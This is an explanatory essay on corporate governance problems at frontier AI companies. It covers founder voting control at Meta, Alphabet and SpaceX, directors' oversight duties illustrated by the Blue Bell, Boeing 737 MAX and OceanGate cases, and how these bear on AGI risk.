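# Corporate Governance Problems at AI Companies and Their Effect on AGI Development

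## How companies are governed and why AI companies raise a special problem

Corporate governance is the set of rules and practices that determine who makes decisions in a company, who can overrule them, and whom they answer to. It has become a safety question because private companies now train the most capable AI models. Several of these frontier AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their executives and directors decide what to train, how much testing is enough, whether staff may use a model before its release, and when to release it to the public. Critics argue that too few people make these decisions, that there are too few checks on them, and that people outside the companies would bear much of the harm from a bad decision.

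### The chain of control in an ordinary company

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015) describes corporate governance as a set of relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders (other groups with an interest in the company, such as workers and suppliers). In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with other senior executives.

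Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove one director or the whole board, with or without a reason. Shareholders normally need a reason if directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year.

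Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty for the company rather than for personal gain. This includes some duty to monitor the company's central risks. But courts rarely ask whether a decision was wise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Delaware's corporate statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is sensible because most directors work part-time, but it means that a board learns much of what it knows from the people it supervises.

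### The agency problem and the external-cost problem

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors would never watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave this complaint its standard form. A principal (here the shareholders) hires an agent (the managers) and delegates some decisions to them. The agent has interests too, so will not always do what is best for the principal. An executive might overpay himself, hide bad news, or turn down a worthwhile gamble because he would lose his job if it failed.

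This is the agency problem. Jensen and Meckling divided its cost into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains because neither works perfectly. Independent directors, audits and pay in company shares are attempts to reduce the total.

An external cost, by contrast, is a harm that an activity does to others and that the person responsible does not pay for. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) used the example of a factory that can choose either a cheap, dirty process or a cleaner, more expensive one. If the managers choose the dirty process, the owners keep all the extra profit, while the damage spreads across the surrounding community. The managers have served the owners well, and nobody has cheated the owners.

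Solving the agency problem can leave the external cost untouched. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping some safety tests is worth $2 billion to an AI company's owners but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would wipe out the $500 billion company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The owners' expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, so on average the shortcut leaves them $1.5 billion better off. The outsiders' expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, so the shortcut causes an expected net loss of $8.5 billion for owners and outsiders combined.

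A chief executive who is perfectly loyal to shareholders would still take a risk that benefits them but endangers others. Closer monitoring by shareholders, or more pay in shares, would make that choice more certain. Lawsuits could not make the company and its shareholders pay for all the harm, because victims could collect little from a ruined company and shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

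Outsiders may also gain from AI, for instance through scientific advances they did not pay for. Laster observes that people tend to do too little of an activity when others collect part of the benefit. If the earlier release brought outsiders more than $8.5 billion of such gains, the shortcut would be worth taking. External costs are therefore a reason to distrust the owners' calculation, but they do not prove that every fast release is a mistake.

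There is a precedent in banking. Armour and Gordon argue in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that, after the financial crisis, the pursuit of shareholder value looks like a faulty guide for any bank whose failure would damage the whole financial system. The damage exceeds what lawsuits can recover from the bank, and it also hurts the bank's own shareholders because most of them hold many other investments.

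*McRitchie* tested whether such shareholders could insist on caution. The plaintiff argued that the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, should serve its shareholders as investors in the whole economy, and so should avoid profits that harm the economy. Laster dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that a company's directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company alone, unless its charter provides otherwise.

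Lawyers differ somewhat on how far directors may go in voluntarily avoiding harm to outsiders. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially. A commentary on the Meta ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), describes a much wider freedom to avoid harming others. The difference is probably small in practice, because a cautious director can usually justify a decision by citing the company's long-term value, and courts usually defer. On either reading, directors must obey the law but have no general duty beyond that to protect outsiders.

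Traditionally, corporate law is meant to protect owners from managers, while regulation, taxes and liability protect everyone else. Laster called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities". Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing excessive risk taking in the financial sector* defends this arrangement for ordinary firms, because their managers cannot weigh every small side effect, but rejects it for firms whose failure could do the public serious economic harm.

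Frontier AI companies look like the second kind of firm. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI developers do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. Government regulation may also be weak. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) warns that officials know less than the developers they regulate, that research can move abroad, and that governments in an arms race may not want to restrain AI development. More therefore depends on the companies' internal governance than is usual in other industries. But *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (Board Agenda, 2023) reports law professor Roberto Tallarita's view that no company structure can replace public control of catastrophic risk for long.

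### Three departures from the ordinary company

Dual-class shares carry unequal numbers of votes, usually to keep founders in control. At Meta, insiders' shares carry ten votes each, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the equity. A chief executive with that much voting control can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people affected, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over how directors balance these interests. Delaware's first ruling on these duties came in July 2026.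 Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude from it, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, that informed and disinterested boards should have significant protection from suits.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit organisation governs a business that can take investors' money. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and adopted this form when donations fell short. The directors of such a nonprofit have a duty to pursue its mission and typically choose their own successors.

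Each form leaves a problem unsolved. A founder with voting control has a fortune at stake and good reason to keep hired managers honest, but he may favour himself over other shareholders and has no added reason to care about outsiders. Public benefit status allows directors to be careful but does little to require it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports scholars' doubts that this status adds much, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider other groups. Nonprofit control goes further, because it takes the choice of directors away from people who profit from risk. But the agency problem returns with the nonprofit board, because hardly anyone can remove directors who are lazy or mistaken. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks* describes a related worry that insulated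 directors may overreach and damage both the mission and the investors.

### The argument in four premises

The case against the present governance of frontier AI companies runs as follows.

1. One person or a small group can take risky decisions alone.
2. Those who could overrule them lack information, independence or practical power.
3. Competitors and investors reward speed.
4. Much of the possible harm falls on outsiders.

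Therefore these companies will take larger risks than the public, and sometimes their own leaders, would accept. Some of these choices will affect how AGI arrives.

The conclusion describes a tendency, and no single premise establishes it. Owners would have their own reasons to demand care if the harm fell mainly on the company, and a powerful founder could wait without penalty if nobody rewarded speed.

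The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that concentrated control adds to the risk. A sceptic can object that competition and external costs would produce the same risks in a company with a large, independent board, so the number of people who decide hardly matters. One reply is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects on the public's behalf and whom the others have to answer. But a founder whom investors cannot remove is also free to go more slowly than they would like. Concentrated control may therefore widen the range of possible outcomes more than it raises the average risk.

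### Structure and character

A structural problem would remain even if equally decent people replaced the present leaders. If the problem is that a particular leader is dishonest, vain or reckless, replacing that leader might be enough to fix it. None of the four premises is about anyone's character.

Decent people can run a company in ways that harm the world. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies to AI. A buyer offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by letting it pollute more. Many shareholders dislike the plan, but each knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who see this coming increase the pollution themselves to keep control of the company.

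The chapter argues that private AI companies face similar pressure, but from employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. Jensen and Meckling made the general point in 1976, when they warned against treating a firm as a person with motives. In their view, a firm's behavior resembles a market outcome, the product of many people with conflicting aims. *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs*, a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the practical lesson that people need procedures for acting on their good intentions.

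An executive's character matters most where governance is weak, because nobody is there to catch the mistakes of a person who can decide alone. An account of an executive's dishonesty is evidence of a structural problem only if it also shows that the people responsible for oversight could not find out about the dishonesty or could not act on it.

### What would count as evidence

Charters, bylaws and share registers provide much of the evidence on whether one person or a small group can decide alone. A founder with most of the votes, or a chief executive who can approve a release without anyone else's consent, would suggest that they can. A rule that requires a second body to agree would be evidence against this, especially if executives have obeyed the rule when it cost them money.

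Documents are less useful for judging whether overseers can use their powers. Actual disputes provide better evidence, because they show whether directors heard of a danger in time, whether they depended on the chief executive for their seats, and whether their decision survived pressure from staff and investors. A case in which a board stopped a project and its decision held would weaken the premise. An absence of public conflict proves little, since the board may settle disagreements early or may never object.

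Executives often blame their rivals for their own haste, so their statements alone cannot show that the market rewards speed. Stronger evidence would be companies cutting tests short or dropping safety commitments soon after a competitor's launch, with internal records linking the two events. Companies that delayed a model and kept their customers, staff and funding would be evidence against that claim.

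One can partly assess whether harm falls on outsiders by comparing the damage from a plausible accident with the company's assets, insurance and legal liability. If most realistic failures would hurt the company's own revenue sooner and more severely than they hurt anyone else, the premise that outsiders bear the harm would be much weaker. The most extreme harms have no precedent, so estimates of them have to rely on models and on evidence from other industries.

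Claiming that a risk is larger than the public would accept requires some measure of what the public accepts, such as surveys or the limits that regulators set for other dangerous technologies. Statements by company leaders that they want a slower pace would support the claim that they are moving faster than they prefer. It is harder to show that a company's decisions affect how AGI arrives, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If a rival would have reached the same capability a few weeks later with the same safeguards, even a reckless decision changed little about how AGI arrives.

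## Control by founders and chief executives

The first premise of the argument is that one person or a small group can take risky decisions alone. It is the easiest of the four to check because listed companies have to publish who holds their votes. But votes are only one source of control. A person controls a decision if they can make or block it despite objections from people entitled to object.

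### Four kinds of control

Voting control is the most visible kind of control a founder or chief executive can have. It lets the holder elect directors, approve or reject a merger, and defeat any resolution other shareholders propose.

Whoever holds most of the shareholder votes can usually appoint the directors, but a company's charter can instead give the right to choose most of the board to one class of shares or to an outside body, as OpenAI has done with its nonprofit Foundation. A person with this power rarely needs to persuade the directors, because he can choose ones who already agree with him.

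A chief executive can also influence a board's decisions by controlling the information it receives. Suppose a safety team finds that a new model sometimes helps users with a dangerous task, but the chief executive's summary for the board describes the test results as broadly satisfactory. The directors then vote freely to release the model, but they base their decision on his summary. They also have little legal reason to investigate further, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports.

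Finally, directors who have the right to dismiss a chief executive may still keep him because they expect staff to leave or investors to withhold money if he goes.

The four kinds of control end in different ways, so a reform aimed at one may leave the others as they were. A founder loses voting control by selling enough shares, and loses the right to appoint directors when the company amends its charter to remove it. Control of information ends when other people can report to the board directly. A chief executive who was too hard to replace loses that advantage when employees and investors decide that they can manage without him.

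Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors. He also runs the company that supplies them with information. If hundreds of his engineers lost faith in him and resigned, he would be a weaker chief executive, but he would still choose the board.

A chief executive with few or no votes can still have power that a table of shareholdings would not show. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually take board seats in return for funding a startup, and can use them to hire and fire senior managers. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days.

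Control that depends on staff loyalty is also less secure than control through a voting majority. Staff who would quit to keep a chief executive in his job might also quit over his decisions, so he can only make decisions they will tolerate. A founder with a voting majority can ignore the staff for as long as the company can function without them.

### The arithmetic of ten votes a share

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all the shares for a majority of the votes. That is half with equal votes, one-eleventh (9.1%) with ten votes a share, and one twenty-first (4.8%) with twenty. For example, if a company has 1,100 shares and the founder owns 100 that carry ten votes each, the founder and the public have 1,000 votes each, so a slightly larger stake would give the founder a majority.

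Suppose a bad decision takes $11 billion off the company's value. A founder with one-eleventh of the shares loses $1 billion, and the other shareholders lose $10 billion. If the decision instead does $11 billion of damage to people outside the company, he loses almost nothing. Courts, regulators or angry customers may make the company pay for some of the damage, but he bears only one-eleventh of what it pays.

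A founder with one-eleventh of the shares bears one-eleventh of any loss and receives one-eleventh of any gain, so a small stake does not by itself make him reckless. His interests differ from the other shareholders' when he stands to get something that they do not, such as the fame of building AGI first or a favourable deal for another company he owns. If this private benefit is worth $1 billion to him, he could destroy up to $11 billion of the company's value to get it before he was worse off, whereas a sole owner would give up no more than $1 billion.

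Harm to outsiders does not fit this pattern, because even a founder who owned every share would have the same financial reason to ignore it.

The same arithmetic can also make caution easier for a founder. If he withholds a dangerous product that would bring shareholders $11 billion, he forgoes $1 billion, and the other shareholders forgo the other $10 billion but cannot vote him out. Whether he uses his position to take risks or avoid them depends on what he wants.

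### Who controls Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), a filing that companies send to shareholders before their annual meeting, Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes in April 2026 with about 13.5% of the shares. The other shareholders had 39.2% of the votes, so they could not have passed a resolution he opposed even if they had all supported it. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reported that shareholders formally rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors at the May meeting. One proposal asked Meta to publish the voting results for each class of shares, which would have made it easier to see what investors other than Zuckerberg wanted. The board opposed it, arguing that Meta's existing disclosures were enough.

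Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI developer Google DeepMind. Together they have about 52% of the votes but own less than 11% of the company, according to a 2026 shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from the investor network PRI. Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes. In its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board asked for permission to set aside another 200 million of these shares for the employee stock plan. Alphabet can keep paying employees in non-voting shares without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

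SpaceX became a frontier AI company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. It sold shares to the public in June. In its prospectus, SpaceX (2026) told investors that Elon Musk would have about 82% of the votes after the sale. He would hold about 46% of the shares, based on the share counts in the same document. According to 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, a later regulatory filing showed that he had 48.4% of the shares and over 85% of the votes at the end of June, counting his options.

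Musk's total includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned but can already vote, with ten votes each. Without them he would still have had about 78% of the votes. He earns most of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on data centres beyond Earth that can supply 100 terawatts of computing a year, so part of his reward depends on building AI infrastructure on an enormous scale.

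| Company | Who has control | Share of votes | Share of all shares | Their part of a $10 billion loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | $1.35 billion |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about 52% together | under 11% together | under $1.1 billion |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 82% | about 46% | about $4.6 billion |

By this measure, Musk has the most control and also the strongest financial reason to avoid losses to shareholders. He could remove that reason by selling his shares, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) point out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that selling any part of his stake would not weaken his control. This is because Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, as CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, noted in a letter to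 SpaceX. Musk could sell every share he has fully earned and still have 1.3 billion that he has not, enough to outvote the other Class B holders, who have fewer than 500 million.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, is privately held and does not publish filings of this kind, so outsiders cannot use them to check who controls it.

### What the boards could do

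The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that at most companies with dual-class shares, the board keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. Meta classifies eleven of its twelve directors as independent. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could order Zuckerberg to hold it back and dismiss him if he refused. But they all stand for election every year, and he has enough votes to replace them. Their decision would last only if he accepted it, or if the matter were settled before he could replace them.

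Stock exchanges call directors independent if they have no job at the company and no other ties that might compromise their judgment. Directors who meet this definition can still owe their seats to the founder's votes.

Alphabet's board has more room to oppose its founders. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a hired manager, and its chair, John Hennessy, is independent. Page and Brin hold two of the ten seats, so the other directors can outvote them at a board meeting. The founders can then use their shares to remove those directors, with or without a reason, but they must agree to do so because neither has a majority alone. Of the three companies, only Alphabet requires two people to agree in this way. If one founder sided with the other shareholders, the directors could keep their seats.

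SpaceX's directors have the least power. Only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, and he holds 91.6% of Class B. In Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision uncommon and said controlling shareholders usually leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace it. SpaceX also qualifies as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors, although its audit committee must be fully independent. The directors could still question Musk, refuse their consent to a project or resign in public, but he could then replace them.

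A public resignation might have more influence than it seems, because it would warn employees, customers and regulators, but the founder would still make the decision. The first premise holds in a strong form at Meta and SpaceX, and at Alphabet it holds for two founders together.

### Do powerful chief executives take more risk?

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) starts from the idea that a company's results should vary more when one person makes the decisions. Extreme proposals tend to lose when several people have to agree, but someone deciding alone can carry out both their best ideas and their worst.

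They tested this on 336 large American companies from the 1998 Fortune 500 list, using data for 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful for having founded the company, being the only manager on the board, or also holding the titles of chair and president. They then estimated each company's expected performance from its other characteristics and measured how far above or below that estimate its actual performance was. Stock returns were more variable at companies with powerful chief executives.

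Companies with more variable returns can do just as well on average. For example, if one group of companies earns between 5% and 15% a year and another earns between −10% and 30%, both could average 10%. An investor with shares in many companies might not mind the wider range, since the good results would offset the bad ones.

The public cannot average out a catastrophe in this way, because unusual care by four developers does not undo a disaster caused by a fifth. Wider variation in judgment among the people in charge could therefore raise the danger even if the average founder is no more reckless than the average board.

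That step goes beyond what the study measured, because share prices are a poor guide to the danger a company poses to outsiders. A drug company's returns may swing because its trials succeed or fail, without making anyone outside the company less safe. Causation may also run the other way, since boards may give a chief executive more power when the business is already uncertain.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. These companies are useful to study because they separate insiders' votes from their claim on the profits, which normally go together. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and a claim on about 40% of the profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when they had more votes.

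Weak companies might be more likely to adopt dual-class shares. To account for this, the researchers used characteristics that predict the share structure but should not directly affect a company's value, such as whether its name includes a person's name. The estimates were similar but had weaker statistical support, so the finding is suggestive. It concerns value to shareholders.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their financial claim widened, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that destroyed shareholder value. This fits the prediction that insiders take more private benefits when they bear a smaller share of the resulting losses.

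Together, these studies support the view that concentrated control makes results more variable and lets insiders serve themselves. None of them measured accidents, injuries or harm to the public, so the claim that concentrated control makes companies more dangerous to everyone else needs other evidence.

### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. On June 18, 2023, *Titan* imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was the company's co-founder and chief executive. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation published its report in August 2025.

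OceanGate's board of directors had the legal power to overrule Rush, but the dives continued. Outside experts had no veto. Shipowners often ask a classification society, a private body that checks vessels against published standards, to approve a design. OceanGate operated *Titan* without that approval and without registering the vessel, and investigators found that the company had exploited confusion about which rules applied.

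In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report that raised concerns about the carbon-fibre hull and the lack of testing for hidden flaws. OceanGate dismissed him within days. He complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and the company sued him. He eventually settled and dropped the complaint. The Coast Guard concluded that OSHA had handled the case slowly, that the two agencies had coordinated poorly, and that the government had missed a chance to intervene early.

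According to the report, OceanGate used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Tony Nissen, a former engineering director, told investigators at a 2024 hearing that most people who disagreed with Rush eventually backed down. After the 2022 expedition, the company had evidence of a problem with the hull but failed to investigate it properly.

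The investigators called the deaths preventable. They mainly blamed the company's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of *Titan*, but also cited the company's toxic workplace culture, weak regulation of submersibles and a poor whistleblower process. They found that Rush had been negligent and said they would have recommended referring him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution if he had survived.

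Rush kept control through his formal position and by removing people who disagreed with him. This also removed the people who might have warned the directors or the passengers. A rule about share classes would not have fixed that, but a protected way for Lochridge to report his concerns to someone with the power to stop the dives might have.

The case also counts against a purely financial explanation of recklessness. Rush was on board, risking his own life. If he misjudged the danger, a larger stake in the company would not have corrected his judgment. Financial incentives can discourage a person from taking a risk he recognises, but they do little if he has convinced himself that the risk does not exist.

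The OceanGate disaster is a single case, so it cannot establish how often powerful founders cause disasters. SpaceX shows that a dominant founder and a good safety record can coexist. Musk also had firm control there, in an industry where mistakes can kill people. Yet the company reports that its Dragon spacecraft has safely carried 78 crew members since 2020, and that its Falcon 9 rocket has succeeded in more than 99% of about 620 launches. Unlike OceanGate, SpaceX needed federal launch licences, and NASA had to certify Dragon before using it for regular astronaut flights. The two companies differed in many other ways, including money and engineering talent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of outside approval.

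### The case for founder control

A founder with a voting majority can delay a dangerous model even if investors want to replace him with someone quicker. He can also refuse to sell the company to a buyer who plans to cut its safety work, even if the other shareholders like the price. Seven co-founders of Anthropic could use their votes in these ways after the company lists its shares, when they will control 50.1% of the votes.

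Meta's directors make a commercial version of the argument, saying that the company's share structure lets them and the management focus on the long term. In 2025 Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its costs, on Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual-reality and wearables division. A chief executive who had to worry about losing his job might have cut that budget years ago. But this spending doesn't show that Meta would delay a profitable project for the sake of other people.

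Investors in founder-controlled technology companies have often done well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class.

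These results seem to conflict with the finding of Gompers, Ishii and Metrick that greater insider voting power is associated with lower company value. But Ritter tracked returns after technology companies listed, while Gompers and colleagues compared company values across industries. Founders of the most promising companies may also be the ones with enough bargaining power to demand extra votes, in which case the share structure did not cause the good returns.

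Ritter's figures measure returns, not safety. A company could earn high returns because its founder is wise, or because other people bear the risks it creates. How founders have used their freedom is more useful evidence about AGI, and at two of the three companies it suggests a preference for speed. Meta lists "Move Fast" first among its core values. SpaceX told investors that it had brought the first cluster of its Colossus II data centre online in 91 days, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a much smaller site, and partly credited the culture that Musk had created. Building a data centre quickly does not mean skipping safety tests, but neither company presents its founder's control as a way to slow down.

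Even people who trust a founder have reasons to want some limit on his power, as Bebchuk and Kastiel argue to Musk's admirers. Musk was 54 when SpaceX prepared to list, and a leader who is excellent at that age may not be at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapable, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name. He is also free to decide how much time he spends on SpaceX.

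Founders' old age is less of a concern if AGI arrives within a few years, because the present founders would probably still be in charge. Sudden death or incapacity remains a concern. An investor who backs a founder because he is careful has no assurance that the next holder of his votes will be careful too.

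## What boards must oversee and why they fail

At a company that no founder controls, the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive and expect its decision to last. The argument's second premise is that directors often fail to use this power, or use it too late, because they lack information, independence or practical strength. Some of the best evidence comes from Delaware lawsuits over contaminated ice cream and a defective airliner. These cases also established how hard a board must look for danger.

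### The duty to monitor

Directors of a Delaware company have an oversight duty, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. Chancellor William Allen set the standard in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company, and Delaware's Supreme Court endorsed it ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach the duty if they don't try to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system they have.

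A shareholder who sues has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were neglecting their job and were not just careless. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

Part of the difficulty comes before any trial, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must give specific reasons to doubt that most of the directors could decide impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Much of the evidence at this stage comes from the company's books and records, which shareholders can demand to see. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore advised directors to document their safety oversight in a form the company could hand over.

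Strine (2019) explained in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that shareholders usually lose oversight suits because they have to concede that some monitoring system existed. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank had paid $50 million in fines after employees broke rules on reporting suspicious transactions, but the directors won because the board had set up a compliance programme. A judge also dismissed a suit against the directors of General Motors, although customers had died, because the shareholders argued only that GM's reporting system should have been better.

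### Ice cream at Blue Bell

*Marchand* showed how badly a board must fail at oversight to lose in court. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made almost nothing but ice cream, had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but according to the shareholder who sued, the directors did not, and the minutes of their meetings contained nothing about listeria. The only sanitation news that reached the directors in 2014 was that an outside audit had gone well.

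In early 2015 listeria spread to Blue Bell's products and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The directors first discussed listeria two days after the first recall, and then left the response to management.

Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, allowed the suit to proceed. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that Blue Bell had to follow food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that following regulations does not show that a board is monitoring anything, and that managers at any company will mention some operational matter at every meeting.

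He asked whether the directors had tried to set up a system for a risk that was "mission critical" to a company with one product, not whether a better system would have saved lives. Two years later a judge applied the same test to Boeing, in a decision that *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described as another in a series of product-safety rulings against directors.

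### The Boeing 737 MAX

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) gives the fullest account of what Boeing's board did. Zurn took the shareholders' detailed allegations as true, as judges must on a motion to dismiss, and the allegations were never tested at trial.

In 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, announced the A320neo, a fuel-efficient airliner that sold well. Boeing had not updated its competing 737 since the late 1990s. It could design a new aircraft, which might take a decade, or fit larger engines to the 737 in about six years. The board chose the larger engines in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, the directors asked about engine options, schedules and contract penalties, but none of them asked whether the change was safe. They then delegated the rest of the project to the chief executive, who did not have to come back to them.

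The larger engines had to be mounted differently on the wings, which tended to tilt the nose too far up in flight. Changes to the aircraft's shape did not solve this, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS originally needed two signals to act, but in 2016 Boeing changed it to need only one, a reading from a single external sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Birds, lightning or freezing weather could make this sensor fail, and MCAS would then push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

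Engineers had proposed a safeguard against false readings in 2013, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training required. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to retrain 737 pilots on a tablet instead of a flight simulator. An internal analysis found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but Boeing assumed pilots would respond in four. Boeing did not properly explain the revised software to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the pilot manuals contained no real description of it.

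Some employees objected, including a senior manager at the 737 factory who warned in the summer of 2018 that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When he said that the military had shut down operations over less serious problems, a superior replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Some of these complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board.

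On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's MCAS software had repeatedly forced the nose down. The FAA soon estimated that the fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before he told the directors about the crash, then assured them that the aircraft was safe. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had not told pilots about the software, he told the board that the article was false. The directors first met about the crash on November 23, in a call Muilenburg had described as optional. At their regular meeting in December, they allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 they decided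 to delay any investigation of their own, probably until the regulators had finished.

On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The pilots had followed Boeing's emergency procedure. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, over Boeing's objection, and it did not carry passengers again for at least twenty months. No minutes or agendas from the months between the crashes mention a discussion of grounding the plane.

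In April, the board created its first committee on aircraft safety. In May, that committee formally asked for information about the cause of the crashes, which no board committee had done before. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet after the first crash.

Zurn found the same gaps at Boeing that Strine had found at Blue Bell. No committee was responsible for safety, the board had no regular time for it, and managers did not have to report on it. Unusually, the shareholders also had direct evidence that directors knew what was missing. After the second crash, the director Arthur Collins urged a colleague to devote a whole meeting to quality and safety, reminding him that every board meeting had begun with those topics at Medtronic, where both had been directors. Zurn let the case against the directors continue, both for failing to set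 up a monitoring system and for ignoring the warning of the first crash.

A safety committee might not have prevented the Lion Air crash. It would have had to find a flaw that the FAA had missed, in software that Boeing's own engineers had misjudged. The second crash is stronger evidence against the board. By then newspapers had reported that the software was suspect, and the directors had had more than three months to ask for an independent opinion. They also had little excuse for not asking, since Boeing had no founder with a voting majority who could have removed them for it.

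### Whom the duty protects

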